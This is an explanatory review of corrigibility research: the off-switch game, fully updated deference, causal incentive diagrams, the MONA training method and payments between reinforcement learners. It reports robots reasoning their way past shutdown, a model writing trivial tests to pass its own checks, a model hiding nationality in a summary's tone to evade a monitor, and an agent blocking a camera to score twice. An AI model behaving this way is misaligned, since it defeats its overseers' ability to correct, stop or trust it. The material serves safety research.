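Suppose the action is worth +6 or −4 with equal chance. Acting yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for the human to decide yields 3 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The advantage of waiting is 2, the smaller of its gains over switching off (3) and over acting (2).

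Decision theorists have long known that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker, and this is the same result with the human's decision as the information. The result requires the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever U was, waiting would yield only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act. Soares and colleagues had earlier, in 2015, proposed changing the robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but the best this achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

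Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the human to a company and the robot to an employee, and mention the economics of incomplete contracts, but their proof uses no contract theory.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting then yields 0.5 × 6 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 4 × e, or 3 − 5e. This is at least 1 as long as e is at most 0.4, so the robot will still wait for a supervisor who is often wrong. The highest error rate it will accept falls as it grows more confident that the action is good.

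| Robot's probability that the action is worth +6 | Acting yields | Waiting yields | Robot waits while e is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 − 5e | 0.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.8 − 5.6e | 0.143 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 5.7 − 5.9e | 0.034 |
| 99% | 5.9 | 5.94 − 5.98e | 0.007 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs. They think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But in their model, confidence reduces deference whether or not it is justified, so a robot that is wrongly 99% sure defers as little as one that is rightly 99% sure.

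A pessimistic robot may not defer either. If it gives +6 a probability of only 10%, acting has an expected value of −3 and waiting has an expected value of 0.6 − 4.2e. When e is above one seventh, both values are negative, so the robot switches itself off without asking.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

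σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human overrules it for a reason, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider both the normal distribution and this model of error unrealistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, they allow any belief and any pattern of error, and show that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case.

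A supervisor who is too cautious can lead the robot to stop deferring. In the example with equal chances, let g be the probability that the human blocks a good action and b the probability that the human allows a bad one. Waiting has an expected value of 3(1 − g) − 2b, while acting without asking has an expected value of 1. If the human approves everything, waiting is also worth 1, so the robot has no reason to ask. If the human never allows a bad action but blocks 70% of good ones, waiting is worth only 0.9, so the robot acts alone.

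Wängberg and colleagues model an unreliable human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which turns a cooperative game into one with conflict. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers that people may be unable to rank two options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind.

Designers might try to preserve deference by making the robot less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this affects the robot's usefulness when the designer is building it for unknown customers. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. Although a human can veto a bad proposal, a very uncertain robot may never propose the good one.

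### Costly questions and repeated play

The game also assumes that there is no penalty for asking. If there is one, a confident robot stops asking, like the assistant that was nearly sure its user wanted coffee. With equal chances, the robot asks if the penalty is below 2, the advantage of waiting. At 95% confidence, it asks only if the penalty is below 0.2.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider it acceptable in many cases for a robot to act without asking permission. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games. They describe a household robot that would be corrigible but almost useless because it asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. A robot that sometimes acts without asking may still switch off when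 told to.

Repetition causes a different problem. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one and the human switches the robot off, so the robot learns only that this action has negative value. Suppose the other action is worth +6 or −4 per round with equal chance. If the robot stays on and proposes it, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 6 × 99 = 297, while switching off yields 0. The optimal robot therefore does nothing for a round and then proposes the second action, even though the human told it to switch off.

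Adding "wait" to the human's possible answers removes the robot's reason to ignore an instruction to switch off. A rational human will answer "wait" when another action might be worthwhile, so an instruction to switch off means that nothing the robot could do is worth doing.

Over many rounds, people also have to judge long plans, and they make more mistakes. The robot could ask about one simple step at a time, but then the number of questions would grow with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the game can destroy strict corrigibility. They find it somewhat reassuring that their robots usually failed by pausing or waiting for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. This reassurance depends on the robot sharing the human's goal, because a robot with the wrong goal would have no reason to fail in these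 safer ways.

### A robot with the wrong reward function

The original result requires the robot and the human to have exactly the same payoffs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, the human's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human recommends an action and the robot decides. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

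A faulty robot learns θ from the human's recommendation and expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value even for a human who gives perfect advice.

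An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a robot with a faulty reward function uses that function to make the decision. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and then shut down any robot that does something else. The payoff is then 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coded obedience covers only the situations where the instruction applies, and the faulty robot still has a reason to avoid those situations. Carey considered two ways of removing that reason. One is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a well-functioning robot shut down, so it produces nothing. The other, known as utility indifference, is to compensate the robot for exactly what it would otherwise have earned. In Carey's simplest version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it has a slight cost, but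 not if avoiding it has a slight benefit. This would be a poor basis for a safety device, since designers can't expect to control every small cost and benefit.

Carey also examined a proposal by Milli and colleagues (2017) for detecting when a robot's model is bad. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, checks whether its model would have predicted the human's instructions, and keeps obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot that mistakes two different actions for one and always performs the worse one. It predicts the human's instructions perfectly, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

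The earlier theorems do not hold in these cases because they assume the robot's beliefs about θ are correct. Adam Gleave, commenting on his post with Freedman, replied that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that to his knowledge the inventors of assistance games never claimed to cover such errors. That is a fair defense of the inventors, but a guarantee that excludes errors leaves out the main case, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong.

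Carey's numbers make the loss large, but the argument does not depend on them. The robot is in the same position as an assistant whose list of possible goals leaves out the right one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether an uncertain agent's conditional obedience is desirable. It is desirable only if the robot's model is sound, which the robot cannot check using that model alone.

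Carey would prefer a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even if its reward function, beliefs and list of actions were wrong. He thought such a system was feasible but did not build one. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined control in terms of cause and effect, but they still knew of no algorithm that makes a system accept correction across plausible toy examples.

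### A robot that knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others: the human is rational, both players want the same thing, and asking the human carries no penalty.

In the main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

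| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, because the assistant now gets the payoff of 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused for fear of a crash. So an assistant with the right goal and a rational supervisor sometimes does best by not asking.

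If the assistant could tell the human the type of code, the human could make every decision, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a player who knows everything the other knows can make the whole decision without lowering the average payoff. In the original game, that player is the human. An assistant that knew everything its user knew would never need to defer, which is worrying because better sensors and faster computation bring assistants closer to knowing that much.

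#### Why more information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show with a second version of the example that an assistant may defer less when its human learns more. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

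If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is that the assistant always asks and the human approves only version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best policy is that the human approves versions 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses version 1.0. These answers are always right for type B code, but for type A code the human gives up a gain of 1 by refusing version 1.0 and takes a loss of 2 by approving version 1.1. The assistant therefore asks about type B code and runs type A code without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, while the assistant asks half as often.

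An assistant may also defer less when it has less information. In another example, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs but may introduce new ones. The help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. Only the programmer knows their own skill level. An assistant that can count the bugs asks first when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many, for an average value of 11/6. If it cannot tell some from many, it asks only when there are few and otherwise acts alone, because an expert loses 1 with some bugs but gains 2 with many. The average then falls to 5/3.

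Garber and colleagues prove that the best joint payoff never falls when either player learns more, even if the assistant defers less as a result. Communication can also reduce deference. They construct games in which an assistant that cannot send any informative message always defers. If it can send one of two messages, it hardly ever defers, but if it can send one of three, which is enough to report everything it knows, it can always defer again. A designer who adds a limited channel to strengthen oversight could therefore weaken it.

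These examples prove only that such effects are possible, and Garber and colleagues ask how often they would arise naturally. They also ask why anyone should mind, given that the assistant's choice maximizes the shared payoff. Their best answer is that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. For example, people may value having the final say, which the game's payoff function leaves out.

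In the examples so far, the human takes account of what the assistant's question implies. Garber and colleagues also study a human who does not, which experiments suggest is closer to how people play. The odd effects on deference remain, and more information can now make the human do worse, so an assistant could have an incentive to leave its user less informed. They also summarize a similar companion result by Emmons and colleagues (2024). In assistance games where people see only part of the situation, an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what they observe, even though it shares their goals. This incentive follows from the structure of the game, so a better learning algorithm would not by itself remove it.

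### What happens when the robot has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an important limitation, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot could also find out, without losing any payoff, whether the action is worth +6 or −4. It would then expect 3 from learning this first and deciding alone, compared with 3 − 5e from asking a human who errs with probability e. It would prefer not to ask whenever e is above zero.

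Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI defers because people know something about its goal that it does not. It would do better to learn this from them and then pursue the goal on its own. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so the problem may arise long before it finishes learning.

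None of this would matter if the AI ended up with the right goal. Yudkowsky worries that its rule for learning from people will be slightly wrong, and that it will then confidently pursue something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that was meant to learn human values but, because of a mistake, can only conclude that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, so it rules those out.

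Suppose that an AI should make one of two products, each equally likely to be the right one, and that it values the right product at 1 and the wrong one at 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5. Letting people switch it off and carry on without it is worth more if their efforts would score above 0.5 by its standards. With a hundred equally likely products, their efforts would only have to score above 0.01, so great uncertainty makes deferring attractive. But staying on, finding out which product is right and then making it is worth 1, so deferring is better only if the AI cannot do this.

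Yudkowsky considers some possible remedies. If the AI believed that people's behaviour revealed nothing about its true goal, it could not learn from them, but it would also have no reason to trust their decisions. If it believed that no evidence could settle what its true goal was, it would average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal. He thinks it needs to believe that its own conclusions would still be wrong after it had considered all the evidence, including people's attempts to stop it. He leaves open how to construct such a belief.

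Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, replied that the Astral Codex Ten post understated the significance of having an AI search for human values. He argued that a proven method for finding square roots is real progress, even though it doesn't write down the answer for any particular number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but objected that if the rule leads to the wrong values, having learned them from people doesn't make the AI any easier to switch off. Russell also maintained that the AI would allow itself to be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper, since it would start with very weak beliefs about human preferences and converge only gradually.

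Another reply is that a good reasoner shouldn't be expected to defer permanently. If an AI has correctly worked out what people want, they may, on reflection, want it to refuse a mistaken order. Gleave is open to this, and doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or desirable. But he gives the example of an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream and treats a request for chocolate as a failure to admit the truth. A careful reasoner that kept meeting such surprises ought to question its own assumptions, but it can do so only if its designers allowed for hypotheses beyond the ones they listed.

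The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can write a learning rule whose end point is close enough to what people value. If so, the loss of deference does little harm. If not, uncertainty about goals delays the conflict without preventing it. Russell's gradual convergence might make the delay long enough to correct the AI, but the off-switch game cannot show how long the delay would be because it lasts only one round.

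In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets deference from the agent's objectives rather than from its uncertainty. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. No gain on the task can therefore make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to longer interactions and to agents that create other agents. The agent won't overrule a mistaken user, such as the toddler in the car, but designers only have to specify obedience correctly, which should be easier than specifying everything people value.

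## Causal diagrams that show what an agent has an incentive to do

Designers rarely know the payoffs and probabilities that determine whether the robot in the off-switch game defers. But they often know which parts of a system affect which others, because they built it. A causal influence diagram records this knowledge as a graph, and simple tests on the graph show which variables an agent could gain by observing or changing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves these tests correct for systems that make a single decision.

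The diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, which the paper calls structure nodes, stand for features of the world, such as a person's opinions. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent maximizes. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B or, if B is a decision, that the agent knows A when it decides. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

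The diagram contains no numbers. A modeller adds them by giving each node except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and random noise. Many such models fit one diagram, and the diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one of them has it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive in every model that fits it, but it can only show that an incentive is possible.

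### Four questions about a variable

Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. Suppose also that race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade, while gender affects none of these. The model receives each applicant's high school and gender, and its decision is the predicted grade. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

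A variable has **value of information** if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The test is to add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and ask whether the variable still carries information about the utility once the agent knows its decision and its other observations. Information can flow along a path in either direction. It stops at an intermediate cause or common cause that the agent knows, and at a common effect unless the agent knows that effect or something the effect influences. The high school passes because it is informative about education and so about the real grade. Race fails because its only path to accuracy runs through the high school, which the model already observes. The test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.

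An optimal agent can ignore any observation that fails this test. Deleting the arrows from these observations to the decision gives the "minimal reduction" of the graph. In the example, this deletes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade.

A variable has a **response incentive** when every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently if the variable changed. The diagram admits a response incentive if its minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the variable to the decision. Race has such a path through the high school.

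A variable has **value of control** if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing both the variable's function and its own policy than by choosing its policy alone. The diagram admits value of control for a variable if the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility node.

An **instrumental control incentive** exists if the agent can affect its utility by means of the variable. The diagram admits one if it has a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. The formal definition compares the agent's ordinary utility, U, with its utility if the variable X alone took the value it would have had under another decision d. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy and for some d and some set of observations,

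E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

The tests give the following results for the grade predictor, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
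| Real grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |

The last column is empty because the model's prediction does not affect the students. The row for race shows why the distinctions matter. Knowing an applicant's race would not improve the model's predictions, but its best predictions still depend on race through the high school. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions.

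If the university hides the high school from the model, the response incentive on race disappears, but race now has value of information, meaning the model would use race if it got access to it, for instance through an unexpected correlation in its other data.

### The recommender

In the paper's other example, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. The user's original opinions affect a stored model of the user, which the system sees when it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions produce the user's influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

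The designers want the system to choose posts that match the user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions to make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. In the diagram, predicted clicks depend on the posts and the stored model, and no arrow runs to them from the influenced opinions.

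| Variable | Path from the posts to it | Path from it to real clicks | Path from it to predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | no | yes | yes |
| Stored model of the user | no | yes | yes |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | no |

A system that chooses posts can have an instrumental control incentive over a user's opinions only if the diagram has a path from the posts to those opinions and a path from the opinions to whatever the designers reward. Both paths exist when the designers reward real clicks. Rewarding predicted clicks instead removes the second path, and with it the instrumental control incentive, but the system still looks for posts that the user would like because they raise predicted clicks.

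Some invented numbers show what this means for behaviour. Suppose that polarising posts polarise the user and balanced posts leave the original opinions alone.

| | User has original opinions | User has become polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on balanced posts | 30% | 20% |
| Clicks on polarising posts | 25% | 40% |

A system rewarded for real clicks gets a 30% click rate from balanced posts and 40% from polarising ones, so it shows the polarising posts and polarises the user. If the user's opinions stayed the same, the polarising posts would get only 25%. The 15-point difference is the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. A system rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions compares 30% with 25% and shows balanced posts.

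The formal definition is broader than the word "control" suggests, because it includes keeping a variable where it is. Suppose polarised users clicked on polarising posts only 28% of the time. The system rewarded for real clicks would then show balanced posts, but it would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because polarised opinions would cut its click rate from 30% to 20%.

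Removing the incentive to polarise users does not guarantee that the system stops polarising them. If users with their original opinions clicked on polarising posts 32% of the time, the redesigned system would still show those posts and polarise people as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition of an incentive does not cover side effects.

The redesign also depends on predicting what the original user would click. A model trained on data from people who had already seen a long series of posts would include the effects of those posts, which could bring the incentive back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

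### Events the agent cannot bring about

The first definitions, from Everitt and colleagues in 2019, equated an "intervention incentive" with positive value of control and an "observation incentive" with positive value of information. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that these definitions applied even to things the agent had no way to control or observe. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if nothing it did could cause one. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

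Their replacements, the control incentive and the response incentive, require a connection to the agent's decision. In the recommender example, the user's original opinions have value of control, since the system might get more clicks if the user had started with different ones. But those opinions have no control incentive, because posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

The 2021 paper kept all four notions, but it restored the traditional names of the older two and renamed the control incentive "instrumental". The older two are still useful for asking what would happen if designers gave a system a new sensor or a new power.

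### More decisions, more agents and human control

The four tests cover one decision, but a modeller can often treat a longer problem as a single decision. In reinforcement learning, that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, or a single step if the modeller assumes a policy for the later ones. For diagrams with several agents, Fox and colleagues studied in 2021 which equilibria to expect, and they also released software for building and analysing the diagrams.

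Researchers have used the diagrams to study reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Russell has suggested that an advanced system might manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. Everitt and colleagues interpret this risk as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour. The recommender example has the same structure, with the user's opinions in place of the overseer. In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed training agents only on effects that reach the reward along acceptable paths, which would remove the need to find a harmless substitute for each reward.

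Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it reacts when someone presses it. But a robot that runs away when someone presses the button is also responding to it. Designers also want the robot to have no incentive to control whether anyone presses the button. Carey and Everitt's 2023 paper on human control combines these concerns in a property called shutdown instructability, which requires a system to follow shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them. They prove that this property leads to appropriate shutdown, preserves the person's autonomy and avoids harming them. A graph alone cannot establish the property, because it depends on how the system behaves and what results.

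### A training method checked with a diagram

The clearest use of these tests on a training method is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, addresses "multi-step reward hacking", in which a system earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces early actions that set up a later exploit. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

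In a causal diagram of ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects later states and their rewards. Every later state and reward therefore lies on a path from the action to utility, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. Later rewards are not utility nodes and do not lead to any, so by the instrumental control test, the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising to the overseer.

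Farquhar and colleagues describe the recommender as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed. They trace training on approval to a 2014 proposal by Christiano. They use the diagram to formalize a point they had already made in words, so the diagram served more as a check on the method than as its source.

#### What the experiments found

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test was a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate high-quality tests.

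In a second experiment, the same kind of model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model beat the 0.4 limit and almost never triggered the monitor, because it learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to the limit, and the swap did not affect its performance.

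The third experiment used a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The researchers had computed the original approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and Heath replaced it with approval from trained classifiers.

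| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are consistent with the analysis. Another test by Farquhar and colleagues supports it more directly. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped the behavior. The method can therefore remove an exploit the agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

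Heath's own result is much weaker evidence. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. He notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. It remains unclear whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

#### When the path comes back

Farquhar and colleagues also tried giving each loan summary to a frozen model, letting it decide, and using the outcome as the approval. The trained model again learned to express nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen model. It had an incentive to do this because, in the diagram, the summary affects the frozen model's decision, which affects the approval, so the decision is back on a path to utility. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan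 seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

This limits what the system can learn. A MONA agent would have difficulty finding a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, because human experts at first took that move for a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented the method as preparation for far more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

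MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues also show that even perfect myopic optimization does not rule out multi-step exploits, because an action that sets one up might also earn high immediate reward, and the agent would take it for that reward. They think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits. That seems reasonable, but it depends on how often such coincidences occur, which the graph does not show.

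### What a graph leaves out

The tests can give wrong answers if the diagram is wrong. Someone drawing the loan system might assume that the monitor keeps nationality out of the summary, and so omit the arrow from nationality to the summary. The graph would then admit no response incentive on nationality, which would be the wrong conclusion because the summary's tone can still convey it. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers often know the causal relationships because they follow from design choices. That is true of what feeds into the reward, but less true of what a language model can put into a paragraph of text.

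Carey and colleagues add that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. A recommender with no incentive to change users' opinions might still have an incentive to lengthen their visits, and if polarised users stay longer, it could change their opinions anyway.

The graphs also do not show how strong an incentive is. A designer choosing between two systems that both admit an incentive to manipulate users would need numbers to compare them. The graphs represent changing causal relationships poorly, and the tests describe optimal policies, which a trained system may not follow.

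### Economics or causal inference

Everitt and colleagues compare their work with mechanism design, which is also about choosing objectives and environments so that an agent behaves well. The main difficulty in mechanism design is that agents have private information or preferences, which matters little to someone building the agent. Everitt and colleagues mainly struggle with working out what causes what, a problem they say is of little interest in most of mechanism design.

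Economics supplied little to this work beyond the word "incentive" and the general aim, and none of the theorems depends on either. Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis, which helps a single decision-maker choose well. Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966, and Ross Shachter defined value of control twenty years later. Everitt and colleagues contributed the first correct proof that the information test is complete, a new test for value of control, and the other two incentives. Their proofs use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and the instrumental control incentive corresponds to what he calls a natural indirect effect.

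The economists' problem returns when the overseer needs help judging actions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could improve its approvals by asking a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, how useful an action will be. In the loan example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to mention the trick. The overseer would then reward the exploit without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem between the overseer and the predictor. A diagram of the trained system alone would not show it.

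## Learned incentives and contracts between reinforcement learners

An overseer and the predictor it relies on could both be AI systems with their own aims. Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups studied games between reinforcement learners, each trained to increase its own reward, and asked whether payments between the players could make them cooperate. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all would gain by cooperating.

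*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a small example called the Escape Room. Two agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only if one agent pulls the lever, and the other can then leave and collect 10. Each agent's own reward for a single step is as follows:

| Agent's move | Other agent does not pull the lever | Other agent pulls the lever |
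|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls the lever | −1 | −1 |
| Goes to the door | −1 | 10 |

Staying put is better than pulling the lever whatever the other agent does, so neither agent has a reason to pull it, and together they miss a possible total reward of 9. When Yang and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learners on this game, the agents either stayed put or headed for the closed door.

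A payment can solve the problem. If one agent pays the other 2 for pulling the lever, the other gains 1 by pulling it and nothing by staying, and the payer still keeps 8 of its 10.

### Why an ordinary learner does not discover paying

Adding a "give reward" action lets agents pay each other, but a giver may learn to stop paying before the payments change the recipient's behavior. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. An agent that gives away 2 units of reward loses them immediately, while the recipient's policy changes only when its training algorithm updates on the payment, and a noticeable change usually takes many episodes.

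This delay does not come up in contract theory, where the agent knows the offer before it acts and responds to it at once.

### Learning through another agent's learning

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others, includes the recipient's learning in the giver's calculation. Besides its policy, each agent has a second neural network, called the incentive function. It takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a payment to each of them, between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

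1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy in the usual way, counting the payments it received as reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise the reward it gets from the game in the second episode, minus a cost for what it gave away in the first.

The fourth step requires the giver to know how a slightly different payment would have changed its own reward. The method uses the chain rule. If η stands for the parameters of the giver's incentive function, θⱼ for the updated policy of recipient j, and J for the giver's reward from the game, then

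∂J/∂η = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂η) × (∂J/∂θⱼ).

The first factor is how the incentives affect what the recipient learns, and the second is how what it learned affects the giver. The method computes the first factor by differentiating through the recipient's learning step.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this does. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Suppose a giver pays c when its partner cooperates and d when its partner defects. One learning step then changes the partner's probability of cooperating by

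k × (c − d − 1),

where k is the size of the step and the 1 is what the partner gives up by cooperating. Cooperation by the partner is worth 2 to the giver, whatever the giver itself does. So raising c by 1 increases the giver's reward in the next episode by 2k a round, and raising d by 1 reduces it by the same amount. The giver therefore keeps raising c and lowering d. Once the difference exceeds 1, the partner cooperates more and more often. Yang and colleagues prove that two agents using the method converge to mutual cooperation.

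#### Payments that cost the payer very little

The proof leaves out the cost of giving, and a giver that bore the full cost would cut its payments to zero. Suppose k is 0.1 and the partner cooperates half the time. Raising c by 1 costs the giver 0.5 a round immediately and brings it 0.2 a round in the next episode. The payment might well be worthwhile in the long run, because the partner would go on cooperating more in later episodes, but the method optimizes only one update ahead.

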